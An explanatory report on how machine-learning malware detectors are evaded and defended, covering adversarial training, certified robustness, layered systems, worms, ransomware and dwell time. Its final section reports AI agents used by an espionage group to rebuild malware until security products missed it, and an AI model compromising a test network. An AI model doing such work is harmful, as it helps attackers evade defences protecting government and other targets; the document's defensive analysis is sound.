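Early academic attacks often evaded detectors almost completely. In *When the Guard failed the Droid* (2020), one alteration cut the detection rate of the Android detector DREBIN to 16%, though similar ones left it at 70% or more. The same alterations cut the other detectors' rates to 0%. DREBIN did better because it alone took features from more than one part of the app.

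Complete antivirus products have resisted altered malware better. *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which the best combination of attacks had an evasion rate of 15.9% against leading products. That is still about one altered program in six, which may be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

The best-known commercial case dates from July 2019, when the security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to evade the antivirus product of Cylance, owned by BlackBerry. The product judged programs with a neural network that relied too heavily on certain details. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019) reports that simple changes got about 85% of the malicious files tested past it. In Cylance's own tests, the figure was 50%. Even at 50%, an attacker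 needs only two tries on average.

BlackBerry (2019) disputed that this was a universal bypass and described it as a way past one component "in certain circumstances". Three days after the disclosure, the company had fixed the scoring on its servers and was preparing an update for customers' computers. The repair added checks for tampering, strengthened the model against features that gained too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

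The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes warnings about software flaws, expected the repair to stop the published attack and make similar ones harder to find. But it thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It based this judgment on experience with other models, such as facial recognition, and said it knew of no public evidence on whether program files were as easy to manipulate.

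Public competitions give a longer record. Vumetric's *Microsoft Sponsors 2020 Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition* (2020) reports that contestants at the 2019 DEF CON hacker conference had full access to three learned detectors, and that many found ways to evade all three at once. Microsoft's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Invites Researchers to Defend and Attack* (2020) announced that the next edition would also be open to defenders. *Against All Odds* (2020) describes the winning defence, which combined several different models with a component that took earlier submissions into account.

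In the 2021 MLSEC contest, no attacker achieved a perfect score against the malware detectors, for the first time. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* reports that the best detectors, which had to keep false alarms under 1%, missed less than 0.2% of almost 90,000 submissions designed to evade them. However, it also reports that the top contestants each altered between 25 and 32 malicious programs so that they got past every detector. The winners made 600 queries for 196 successes, or about one success for every three queries. The low miss rate is an average over all contestants' attempts, most of which failed, so it is a poor guide to what the best attacker can do.

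### Attackers who know the defence

The top two attacking teams in 2021 were also the top two defending teams. CUJO AI attributed their advantage to detailed knowledge of their own defences. This kind of knowledge is the main reason researchers now evaluate a defence against attackers who have studied it.

Many defences looked good until someone designed an attack specifically against them. Hoffman describes a study from February 2020 in which such attacks defeated 13 defences presented at leading machine-learning conferences. The inventors had already tested each defence against repeated attacks, so their tests were inadequate too. A defence can easily stop every attack that existed when its inventors built it, because none of those attacks was designed to defeat it.

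An attacker can prepare without inside information. Anyone can buy an antivirus product and study it, and Hoffman cites a report that a unit of the Chinese military was buying foreign ones, probably to find ways around them. An attacker can also practise on a substitute model, because an input that deceives one model will often deceive another trained for the same task. Jurečková and colleagues gave their simulated attacker full access to the detector, following Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works.

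*Adversarial Patterns* (2022) recommends testing a defence against the strongest known attacks, both with and without knowledge of the model, and then strengthening the attacks to see how quickly the defence fails. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a 2025 competition for Android malware detectors that followed similar principles. Two of its three tracks ranked detectors by their detection rate under attack, with a false alarm limit of 1%, and used results on unaltered malware only to break ties. The third track measured the detectors' ageing with the AUT score.

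### Training on altered malware

The most common defence is *adversarial training*. The defender attacks the detector, labels the altered programs that got through as malicious, and trains the detector on them. In mathematical terms, the defender looks for the model settings θ that minimise

the average, over training programs x, of the maximum, over allowed changes δ, of L(θ, x + δ)

Here L measures how wrong the detector's verdict is, and the allowed changes are those that leave the program working. The maximum represents the attacker's best change against the current detector. There are too many possible changes to calculate it exactly, so the defender uses an automated attack to search for changes that fool the detector. The detector therefore learns to resist only the kinds of change that this search can find.

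One round of training is often too little, because the attacker can respond to the new detector. Jurečková and colleagues repeated the exchange until the attack found no new way through, which took three to five rounds. They call this co-evolution. The table gives the evasion rates for three malware families:

| Malware family | No defence | One retraining | Co-evolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% |
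| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% |

Retraining the detector once did almost nothing against DCRat. The attack produced a full batch of 155 evasive programs in each of three rounds, and none after that. A defender who stopped after two rounds would probably have concluded that retraining didn't work.

The final rates are impressive, but they come from a small and favourable test. The researchers chose these three families because their attack had done well on them, and they trained a separate detector for each one, always with the same type of model. They used 500 files per family, half of them harmless. The final test probably included only about 50 malicious programs per family, since 1.89% is one in 53. Even if none of 50 programs evaded detection, the true evasion rate could still be as high as 6%.

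The test is also too small to measure false alarms. A detector that raises none on about 50 harmless files might still flag several per cent of harmless files in use, which would be too many for any analyst to handle when malware is rare. And the attacker used the same attack framework throughout. The results show that a defender can block one set of changes almost completely, but that defence does not carry over when an attacker invents another kind of change.

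### Resisting attack while keeping up with drift

A detector in use also has to be retrained for new malware, and resistance to altered malware learned from last year's programs may not work on this year's. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, studied a detector that adapts every month to recent Windows malware using a small number of labelled files. In their 2024 data, between 27% and 50% of each month's malware families had not appeared the month before.

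One attack changed the detector's input numbers directly, with full knowledge of the model, and evaded the undefended detector every time. Another changed the program itself, with access only to the detector's score, and succeeded 13% of the time. Adversarial training reduced these rates to as little as 3.2% for changes to the numbers and to 5.1% for changes to the program.

But each defence worked reliably only against the kind of attack it had trained on. Detectors trained on altered programs failed every time against altered numbers, and training on altered numbers gave no consistent protection against altered programs. The size of the changes used in training also mattered. At a false alarm rate of 2%, the most resistant of the detectors trained on small changes to the numbers failed about 70% of the time against larger changes, compared with 9% for a detector trained on the larger changes.

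The result for altered programs matters more in practice, since an attacker may be unable to build a program that matches the altered numbers. But the 13% is less reassuring than it looks. The same attack succeeded over 90% of the time against another detector, and Li and colleagues think theirs resisted it mainly because of the type of model it used. They also tested the attack only on malware that all nine versions of their detector had caught, which probably excluded the programs that were easiest to hide.

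The drawbacks of training on altered malware depended heavily on the malware's age. Training on altered versions of recent malware lowered the detection rate on ordinary malware by at most 4 percentage points and roughly tripled the training time. Adding altered versions of older malware cut the evasion rate only from about 5% to 3%, but it lowered the detection rate on ordinary malware by 32 to 44 points and made each monthly update take 77 times as long as with no defence.

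### Proofs that a change cannot alter the verdict

*Certified robustness* is a proof that no change below a stated size can alter the detector's verdict on a given file. Within that limit, it covers even changes that nobody has tried, about which adversarial training gives no assurance.

Many certificates rely on voting. Suppose a detector cuts a file into 100 pieces, judges each piece separately and takes the majority verdict, and that 80 pieces are judged malicious. An attacker who alters 29 pieces, in any way, can change at most 29 votes. That leaves at least 51 votes for "malicious" against 49 for "harmless", so the verdict stands. In general, if m pieces vote "malicious" and h vote "harmless", the verdict is safe as long as the attacker alters fewer than (m − h)/2 pieces.

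Each vote uses only part of the evidence, which can reduce accuracy. Gimenez and colleagues note that a similar, earlier voting method made a Windows malware detector significantly less accurate. A certificate also guarantees only that the verdict will stay the same, so it is no help if the detector has already missed a malicious program.

*Towards Certified Malware Detection* (Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier certified detectors, each of which covers only certain changes. One covers material added to a file or patched into it, and another covers changes to a single continuous stretch of bytes. Neither would help much against a metamorphic virus, because it rewrites its whole body.

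Giri and colleagues tried to cover such rewriting by voting on the detector's features instead of pieces of the file. Their detector describes a program with 2,381 numbers, sorted into groups of about 50. It makes 50 copies of this description, blanks out a random fifth of the groups in each, adds noise and takes a majority vote. The 50 copies are a sample of all the possible ones, so the certificate needs a statistical margin. If all 50 are judged malicious, there is 95% confidence only that at least about 93% of all possible copies would be.

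The certificate covers changes to the numbers up to a certain size. It protects against a rewritten program only if the rewriting changes the numbers by no more than that, and the attacker is free to make large changes.

Gimenez and colleagues avoid limits on size altogether. They start from a list of things the attacker is able to do, and call a detector robust if none of them, in any combination or amount, can turn a verdict of "malicious" into "harmless". Their design has two parts:

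1. Use only features that the attacker can increase but not decrease. Without a program's source code, for example, it is easy to add sections to it but hard to take any away.
2. Use a *monotonic* model, whose score never falls when a feature rises.

Any change the attacker can make then leaves the score the same or raises it, so a program above the threshold stays above it.

This guarantee is stronger than one that covers only small changes, but it depends on the list being right. Someone who rents malware may not have its source code, while the person who wrote it does and can remove things the proof assumes will stay. Gimenez and colleagues accept that the list has to be updated as attackers' abilities grow.

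Accuracy also drops. Their hand-picked set has only 40 features, compared with thousands in standard sets. They also report that an earlier monotonic detector lost significant detection performance. A monotonic detector of this kind can't let signs of harmlessness outweigh suspicious ones, because an attacker could fake the signs of harmlessness. But legitimate software has those signs too, so ignoring them makes false alarms harder to avoid.

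Gimenez and colleagues also proved that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotonic one with suitably transformed features. In principle, a monotonic detector therefore need not be less accurate than other detectors that resist the same changes, but the right features are hard to find. Their second detector, ERDALT, learns them from examples of attacks, but it loses the guarantee against changes missing from those examples.

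### Accuracy against robustness

Hoffman argues that these drawbacks have a common cause. The features an attacker can fake are often useful for recognising ordinary malware, so a detector that stops relying on them gets worse at that task. Some researchers think accuracy and robustness may be "fundamentally at odds".

For most uses of machine learning, a developer can weigh this drawback against the chance that anyone will attack. Hoffman gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes once in a million miles but is easy to deceive. If attacks are unlikely, a developer might reasonably prefer it to a car that is hard to deceive but crashes ten times as often. Malware detectors always face attackers, so their developers must choose between catching more ordinary attackers and catching more of those who target the detector itself. An antivirus company whose customers mostly face ordinary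 malware will tend to focus on ordinary attackers, which may leave a government office using the same product more exposed to a skilled one.

Hardening a detector can weaken its ordinary detection, but the size of the loss varies widely. Li and colleagues found losses from a few percentage points to more than 40, whereas co-evolution did not make the detectors of Jurečková and colleagues less accurate on unaltered files. For Strab, accuracy rose from 90% to 98%, perhaps because the altered programs added useful examples to a small training set. The trade-off isn't inevitable, but a defender who hardens a detector should expect to lose some ordinary detection until tests show otherwise.

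### Several detectors together

Defenders can also leave the learned detector imperfect and put other defences around it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) argues that other design choices may remove the risk without the loss of accuracy. Hoffman reports that altered malware from laboratory studies rarely threatens real users, because it no longer works or another part of the product catches it. Microsoft's antivirus, for instance, used three monotonic models alongside other kinds of detector. But adding more models of the same kind may not help much, since they can learn the same misleading shortcut.

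Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, measured how much the layers of a malware detector contribute. Their system checks a file against signatures, then with a static learned detector and, if necessary, with a behavioural one. They attacked it with altered versions of 700 malicious programs.

In the most robust version of the system, the signatures, its oldest technique, stopped about 75% of the attacks when the attacker didn't know them, but only about 25% when the attacker knew them and avoided the patterns they match. This is a good reason for antivirus companies to keep some of their detection rules on their own servers, although many signatures are still stored on customers' computers, where attackers can extract them.

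Ponte and colleagues also found that saving time made the system easier to evade. In the most robust version, every file that the earlier layers hadn't identified went on to behavioural analysis, so the average file took at least four seconds. Faster versions took about a tenth of that, because the static detector could clear a file on its own when it was confident. But an attacker could then avoid behavioural analysis by making the static detector confident that a malicious file was harmless.

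To save time, the researchers trained the behavioural layer of one version on only 3,373 recordings instead of 67,611, and that layer stopped almost none of the altered programs that got past the first two layers. Ordinary tests would not have revealed this weakness, because this version, the fastest to train, still detected about 96% of unaltered malware at a false alarm rate of about 1%.

Even the best version is probably less robust than these tests suggest. The attacks targeted only the signatures and the static detector, because the researchers knew of no stable public tools for attacking the behavioural layer. They also didn't optimise any attack against the whole system, since each attempt would have had to wait for the behavioural analysis. An attacker willing to wait would do at least as well. Even when an attack failed, altered programs that got past the early layers had to go through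 the slow behavioural analysis, and Ponte and colleagues suggest that someone might overload the system by sending many of them.

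## What limits the damage, and what damage defenders cause

Every detector described so far misses some malware, and skilled attackers can get a lot past them. Yet most people use computers every day without serious loss. One reason is that attackers must do more than evade the detector. A malicious program also needs a flaw or a permission that lets it do harm, and usually a way to reach other machines. The victim may also be able to undo the harm afterwards. Defenders can act at each of these points without recognising the program as malware.

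Fast worms are a good test of this, because they spread without human direction and leave almost no time for anyone to recognise them.

### Three fast worms

On 2 November 1988 Robert Morris, a student at Cornell, released a worm on the internet, then a research network of about 60,000 computers. The worm spread through two flaws in common software and through weak passwords. GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), an investigation by the US Congress's auditors, says it reportedly infected up to 6,000 computers within hours. University experts removed it from most sites in two days. It mainly wasted computing and staff time, but GAO thought a few changes could have made it far more destructive.

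The Slammer worm, released in January 2003, spread much too fast for experts to remove it by hand. It attacked Microsoft's database software. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, one infected machine would become 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. Code Red, a large worm of 2001, doubled every 37 minutes and would have needed about ten hours to reach the same number.

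Slammer soon clogged the networks it was using, which slowed it down, but it still infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) counted at least 75,000 infected machines. Many network operators began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour. This relieved the congestion but prevented almost no infections, because Slammer had already run out of machines to infect. The worm carried no code designed to do harm, but its traffic led to cancelled flights and put cash machines out of action.

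WannaCry, a ransomware worm released on 12 May 2017, affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). Salim Neino, whose company Kryptos Logic helped stop the attack, thought 1 to 2 million was more likely. In *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino* (2017), he told the US Congress that the company's researchers were examining the code when they saw that WannaCry checked whether a certain random-looking web address existed. They registered the address, and this turned out to be a kill switch that stopped the worm from locking files. Over the next month, the kill switch blocked more than 60 million infection attempts.

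No malware detector ended any of these outbreaks. Defenders were also lucky that two of the worms did little deliberate damage and that the third, WannaCry, had a kill switch. Neino warned that the response could have broken down completely if WannaCry had lacked the kill switch and had used a flaw with no available fix.

### Defences that don't have to recognise malware

Software companies issue *patches* to fix the flaws that attacks rely on. Microsoft patched the flaw behind Slammer about six months before the worm appeared, and the flaw behind WannaCry almost two months before that attack. The National Audit Office found that every organisation in England's National Health Service (NHS) that WannaCry infected was running an unpatched or unsupported version of Windows. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the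 patch.

Patching can't stop attacks that come before the patch is released. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates that attackers now begin using a flaw seven days before its patch comes out, on average. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could skew that average heavily, so it doesn't show that most attacks come before the patch. But the time left for patching is shrinking. According to Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026), the median time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws fell from 8.5 days to 5 in a year.

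Safer default settings protect people who never change their settings. WannaCry spread through a file-sharing protocol from the early 1990s. Kaspersky's *The chronicle of WannaCry* explains that Windows had used a newer version by default since 2006 but still supported the old one so that old software would work. If Microsoft had turned off the old version by default, many unpatched computers would have been safe from WannaCry. The benefit of a good default is hard to measure because nobody counts the attacks it prevents.

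Approved-software lists and app stores block everything that nobody has approved. Google's Android security review for 2018 reported harmful apps on 0.08% of devices that installed apps only from its own store. Devices that also installed apps from elsewhere were about eight times as likely to have harmful apps. Part of that difference may arise because people who install apps from elsewhere take more risks in general. Google also scans the apps in its store, so detection accounts for part of the store's lower rate.

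Restricting what programs can do reduces the harm when a malicious one gets in. An intruder on an ordinary employee's computer often looks for an administrator's password left in its memory, because that password may give access to every machine in the company. Windows can keep such secrets in a separate compartment that the intruder can't reach even after taking control of the machine. Neino credited compartments and similar measures with making mass attacks on browsers and web servers measurably harder, but gave no figures.

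Separating networks stops an infection in one place from reaching others. The National Audit Office concluded that properly managed firewalls, which control the traffic between networks, would have protected NHS organisations from WannaCry whether or not they had patched. But disconnecting in an emergency can itself disrupt services. WannaCry locked devices at 34 of the 236 NHS trusts, which run England's hospitals. Another 46 reported disruption without reporting infection, for example because they had shut down email as a precaution. Slammer was easy to block because it used a channel that few important services needed. Moore and colleagues noted that if it had used ordinary web traffic, blocking that traffic could have done more harm than the worm.

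Backups let a victim restore files without paying the ransom. WannaCry had earned its makers less than $100,000 by the time The Conversation published *How WannaCry caused global panic*, partly because it mostly hit large organisations with backups. Better evidence comes from 481 ransomware attacks recorded by the Dutch police and a Dutch security firm, in which victims with recoverable backups were 27.4 times less likely to pay, according to GÉANT's *University of Twente maps decision making process for ransomware victims*. Organisations with good backups are probably better run in other ways too, so the backups may not explain all of the difference.

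Attackers evidently think backups matter, because they now try to destroy them before making their demands. In a survey described in Sophos' *The impact of compromised backups on ransomware outcomes*, victims whose backups attackers had compromised were almost twice as likely to pay as other victims, and their median demand was $2.3 million instead of $1 million. Backups also don't help against threats to publish stolen data.

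Police can arrest attackers or seize the servers they use to control infected machines. An international operation in January 2021 took down Emotet, a network of 1.6 million infected computers, but Emotet was back before the end of the year. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) reports that when police break up a ransomware gang, the surviving gangs often take in its members. In early 2026 the ten largest groups accounted for 71% of the victims named on the gangs' websites, up from a low of 57%. Police action delays the gangs and costs them money, but so far it hasn't reduced the number of attacks for long.

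### Does defence at machine speed need AI?

Marcus Hutchins, who led the work on WannaCry's kill switch, thinks defences like these make defensive AI largely unnecessary. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, published in September 2026, he urges companies to "stop trying to fight AI with AI". He points out that worms were spreading at machine speed decades before language models existed, and that a language model is slow by comparison. WannaCry could have infected hundreds of systems in the time a chatbot takes to answer "hello".

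Attacks that still depend on human intruders are also getting faster. Hutchins cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike showing that intruders in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from the first machine to a second one or to greater privileges. The fastest took 27 seconds. But the average had been falling steadily since before ChatGPT, so he doubts that AI explains the decline.

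He thinks faster detection alone wouldn't fix this, because after an alert somebody has to confirm it, declare an incident and get permission to shut systems down, which can take days. If shutting the intruder out takes 30 minutes, an average attacker wins even when the alert is instantaneous. He would instead make the intrusion unproductive by protecting stored passwords, giving accounts only the privileges they need and stopping office computers from connecting to one another. For alerts that are almost never false, such as an attempt to copy passwords from memory, he would have the software cut off the machine immediately, which existing products can do with simple rules.

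Hutchins also cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's model Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, although the network was deliberately vulnerable and nobody was defending it. He estimates that each success cost roughly $8,000 to $42,000, enough to hire several human intruders. This is his weakest evidence, because the success rate was still rising as the institute allowed the model more computation, and Anthropic has since released newer Mythos models. His claim that few attackers use AI may also soon be out of date, given the incidents of 2026 in which AI models entered outside systems.

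In the Slammer study, Moore and colleagues concluded that system administrators had no conceivable way to respond to such a worm, so defences had to detect and react automatically. Hutchins can accept this reply, because a defence can react automatically without using AI.

A better reply is that organisations don't do basic security work. In 1989 GAO complained that sites failed to install fixes through neglect or lack of expertise. Before WannaCry, the NHS's technology agency inspected security at 88 trusts, and none passed. Hutchins himself says that executives avoid this work because it is slow, costly and disruptive. If AI could do much of it cheaply, by finding flaws, testing patches and removing unnecessary privileges, it might be worth more to defenders than another detector.

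Hutchins's automatic rules also need an obvious signal. An intruder who logs in with a real employee's password and uses the company's own tools may never trigger one, and telling that intruder from the employee takes judgement. Hutchins seems right that speed is a poor argument for defensive AI, since prevention and simple rules are faster, but AI has more to offer where defenders have more work or more ambiguous cases than their staff can handle.

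### Watching whole computers

Ambiguous cases are the daily work of a *security operations centre*, a team that watches an organisation's computers for intruders. It relies on behavioural detection applied to whole machines instead of single files:

1. Software on each computer records what happens there, such as which programs start, what they change and where they connect.
2. It sends these records to a central system, which compares them with rules or learned models and raises alerts.
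3. Analysts look into the alerts, using records from other machines to work out what the intruder has reached.
4. If the intrusion is real, they isolate the affected computers, replace stolen passwords and remove whatever the intruder left behind.

This can catch intruders who use no malware. Mandiant's *M-Trends an evolving threat* describes cases from 2011 that the security company investigated. Only 54% of the compromised machines contained malware, so a perfect malware scanner would have missed the other 46%. In every case the intruders used valid passwords.

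According to Hutchins, the most common failure is that the software raises the right alert and the organisation responds too slowly. Often the team has switched on every available rule and is overwhelmed by false alarms, which are to be expected when real intrusions are rare. Ignoring minor alerts to reduce the load has become dangerous. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that when one criminal group breaks in and passes the access to another, the median time before the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Mandiant therefore advises treating routine malware alerts as urgent, which will be hard for a team that can't keep up with the alerts it already has.

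Some equipment can't run the monitoring software, including many of the devices that connect a company's network to the internet. Intruders who hid a program called BRICKSTORM on such devices stayed for an average of 393 days. Many companies keep their records for only 90 days, so by the time they found the intruders, they could no longer see how the break-in had begun.

### How long intruders go unnoticed

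*Dwell time* is the time between a break-in and its discovery. Mandiant has published the median dwell time in its investigations each year since the early 2010s. The figures for 2012 and 2013 come from Silicon Republic's *Advanced cyberattacks can go undetected for typically 229 days* (2014), and those for 2023 and 2024 come from *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025).

| Year | Median dwell time | Victims who found the intrusion themselves |
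|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 days | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 days | – |
| 2013 | 229 days | – |
| 2023 | 10 days | – |
| 2024 | 11 days | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 days | 52% |

The median time to discover an intrusion fell from 416 days to 14, but much of that fall may come from a change in the attackers rather than better detection. A ransomware gang has to announce itself to get paid, often within days of breaking in, whereas a spy tries never to be noticed. Suppose that 40 of 100 intrusions are ransomware, discovered after 5 days, and the other 60 are espionage, discovered after 100 days. The median is 100 days. If 60 are ransomware and 40 are espionage, the median drops to 5 days, even though nobody has become any better at finding intruders.

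Mandiant's data fit this explanation. In 2024 the median was 5 days when the attackers told the victim, 10 when the victim found the intrusion and 26 when an outsider did. The rise to 14 days in 2025 came as espionage groups grew from 8% to 16% of the attackers Mandiant tracked, and espionage cases had a median of 122 days.

The figures also cover only one company's clients and leave out undiscovered intrusions. Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Detection at dusk* (2025) cites different medians from other companies, with seven days from Palo Alto Networks and two from Sophos, whose figure includes customers it was already monitoring. Medians also vary by region. ASIS International reported Mandiant medians from 2016 of 520 days in the Asia-Pacific region and 149 worldwide.

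The last column is better evidence of progress. In 2011 almost every victim learned of the break-in from someone else, but by 2025 about half found it themselves. Ransomware can't easily explain that rise, because a ransom note counts as notice from the attacker. Even so, the 14-day median is far longer than the 29 minutes an average intruder needs to move beyond the first machine.

### What ransomware costs

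Victims paid ransomware gangs about $820 million in 2025, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* reports that the gangs claimed 50% more attacks than in 2024, while the share of victims who paid fell to a record low of 28%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* notes that the total was somewhat lower than in 2020 and 2021.

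The 8% decline is doubtful because it compares the first count for 2025 with a revised figure of $892 million for 2024. Chainalysis first counted $813 million for 2024, and measured against that, payments rose about 1% in 2025. Still, it is good news for defenders that payments stayed roughly level while attacks rose by half.

Official figures are far lower. The FBI's complaint centre received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025, with losses of just over $32 million, according to Matishak in *FBI*. Many victims never complain, and those who do often leave out the costs of downtime and recovery, as Security Point Break (2026) notes. These costs can be far higher than the ransom. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that estimates such losses, put the cost of the 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover at £1.9 billion, about three times all the ransom payments Chainalysis traced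 that year. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 victims, found that the average cost of recovery rose even though the median payment fell.

The same FBI centre recorded $17.6 billion in losses from online fraud, much more than from ransomware. These losses came mainly from investment scams and other schemes that persuade people to hand over money. Many of these schemes need no malware, so malware scanners can't detect them. Some criminals may have chosen fraud because malware has become harder to profit from, in which case low malware losses overstate how much safer people are.

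### Damage done by defenders

Security software can disable a computer. On 21 April 2010 McAfee sent a routine update that caused its antivirus program to misidentify an essential Windows XP file as a virus. The program removed or quarantined the file, and affected computers lost their network connections or restarted repeatedly.

This single false alarm would hardly have changed McAfee's false alarm rate in a laboratory test. But thousands of computers had the same file and received the same update, so they all failed together. A false alarm rate measures mistakes per file, not how many machines each mistake affects or how much they depend on the file.

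CrowdStrike's failure on 19 July 2024 was much larger. The company sent a faulty update to its monitoring software, which ran in the core of Windows, where an error can crash the whole machine. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers kept crashing as they started, so someone had to repair them by hand.

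By the WannaCry estimates above, CrowdStrike's update disabled 4 to 40 times as many computers as the worm affected. The worm was still worse for a typical victim, since it could destroy files permanently.

The features that made these errors so large have good reasons behind them. Monitoring software needs deep access to see what malware is doing and to stop malware from switching it off. Vendors send updates to everyone at once because a customer who waits is unprotected against the newest attacks. Sending an update to a small group first would catch many faults but delay it for everyone else. Slammer spread in only ten minutes, but few attacks are that fast, so a short trial seems worth the risk for most updates.

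Deep access also makes security products attractive to attackers. The Witty worm of March 2004 spread through a flaw in firewall software from Internet Security Systems, so its victims were exposed only because they had installed protection. It infected about 12,000 computers and gradually overwrote their disks. More recently, Kutscher reported that groups linked to China were finding and using previously unknown flaws in security appliances, the devices companies install to guard their networks. Many of these devices can't run monitoring software, so an intruder inside one is unusually hard to detect.

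### How much of this detection can claim

Malware has not made computers too dangerous to use, even though scanners have missed large shares of new malware and intruders still go unnoticed for weeks. Nobody has measured how much detection contributed to this, which would require comparing similar organisations with and without detection tools.

Detection probably does the most to limit everyday infections. Complete antivirus products stop nearly all common malware in laboratory tests, and without them the other defences would face far more attacks. Email phishing fell to 6% of Mandiant's cases in 2025, which Kutscher attributes to better automatic controls. Attackers responded by phoning people instead, and voice phishing rose to 11%.

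Detection deserves much less credit in the worst cases. It stopped none of the three worms, and in Mandiant's 2025 ransomware cases, 44% of victims learned of the attack from the attackers, while 41% discovered it themselves. Patches, network barriers, backups and victims' refusal to pay did the most to limit those losses. The attackers' choices also helped, since whoever wrote Slammer could have made it erase every machine it reached but did not.

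## Language models that rewrite malware and that analyse it

The writer of a polymorphic virus could automate the changes from one copy to the next, but once antivirus companies had learned to detect the virus despite those changes, someone had to write a new way to disguise it. Defenders also had to work by hand, taking apart each puzzling new program. Language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can now do much of both jobs. This matters mainly because it changes how quickly each side can respond to the other.

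### Malware that AI rebuilds after detection

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes an attacker that automated its response to being detected. Anthropic calls the group GTG-20006 and considers its methods and targets consistent with Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly government and defence bodies in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. It used AI agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by themselves, to check whether security products detected its malware. When a product did, the agents kept altering and rebuilding the malware until it went undetected.

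This kind of attacker used to build its own tools, and replacing them took a lot of skilled work once defenders had signatures that recognised them. Anthropic argues that, "at least in theory", AI has shifted the burden back onto defenders, because a capable attacker can now get past detections faster than defenders can develop them. Its concern is with defenders who rely on "static detections alone". It also warns that the cases in its report "aren't typical misuse", since it picked the most notable and novel ones.

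Anthropic doesn't say how long a rebuild took or how long each version lasted, so the claim about speed is hard to judge from outside. Data from ReversingLabs, a company that sells malware analysis, allows a partial check. The company says it had classified the group's malware weeks before Anthropic's report came out. In 25 days it received five builds of one component, which belonged to two variants of the code, and it can't tell whether AI made them. A person could probably produce one build every five days, although the group may have made others that never reached ReversingLabs.

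### Why the speed of rebuilding matters

A simple model with invented numbers shows why the attacker's rebuild time matters. Suppose defenders need two days to get customers a signature for a new build, and the attacker then needs five days to make a replacement. The malware is undetected for two days out of every seven, or 29% of the time. If agents can rebuild the malware in an hour, each round lasts 49 hours and the malware is undetected for 48 of them, or 98% of the time.

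In general, if a signature takes time s and rebuilding takes time r, then

share of time undetected = s / (s + r)

Only the ratio of the two times matters, so defenders can undo the attacker's gain by speeding up as much as the attacker did:

| A signature takes | Rebuilding takes | Undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 5 days | 29% |
| 2 days | 1 hour | 98% |
| 1 hour | 1 hour | 50% |
| 24 minutes | 1 hour | 29% |

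In the last row, defenders regain the original level of protection, but to do so they would have to write a new signature for this malware every 84 minutes instead of every week, or 120 times as many. This is roughly what Anthropic means by shifting the cost. No team of human analysts could sustain that rate against many attackers at once.

One assumption in the model is that every rebuild makes the malware undetected again. This is true for signatures that match one exact file, but not for behavioural detection. A rebuilt password stealer still has to access the passwords and send them somewhere, so a rule that detects this behaviour also covers builds the attacker hasn't made yet.

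How much that helps depends on how the detector fails. Suppose it catches nine builds out of ten, at random, and the attacker can tell which ones it catches. The attacker needs ten tries on average to find one that gets through. If each try takes five days, the share of time the attacker is undetected falls from 29% to about 4%, but if each try takes an hour, it falls only from 98% to 83%. Even a detector that catches 99 builds out of 100 would leave the faster attacker undetected about a third of the time.

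A detector that is good on average gives much less protection against an attacker who can easily rebuild the malware. Defenders want a rule that detects something the malware needs in order to work, because that rule will also catch the rebuilt versions. Hiding the detector's verdicts also helps, because the agent rewriting the malware then can't use them to decide when to rebuild.

### How much AI-made malware reaches victims

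Other evidence suggests that malware with some link to AI has so far been ordinary and easy to stop. For *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, collected 405 malicious files connected with AI and looked for them on customers' computers. It found only 12 of them. The company's products raised an alert for all 12, and Unit 42 says they blocked every attempt to deliver a sample to a customer.

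Most of the other files were never meant to be used on victims. Many were demonstrations by researchers, including ransomware with a payment address from which nobody could collect the money. Others came from companies testing their own defences. A third group was ordinary malware that used the name of a well-known AI product to persuade people to open it.

Unit 42 concludes that AI changes how people write malware but not how the malware runs, so existing behavioural detection still works. One of the 12 files, an installer for a fake recipe app that reached more than 50 organisations, supports this. Its digital signature made it look legitimate and at first kept static detection from flagging it, but other checks, including a sandbox run, detected it.

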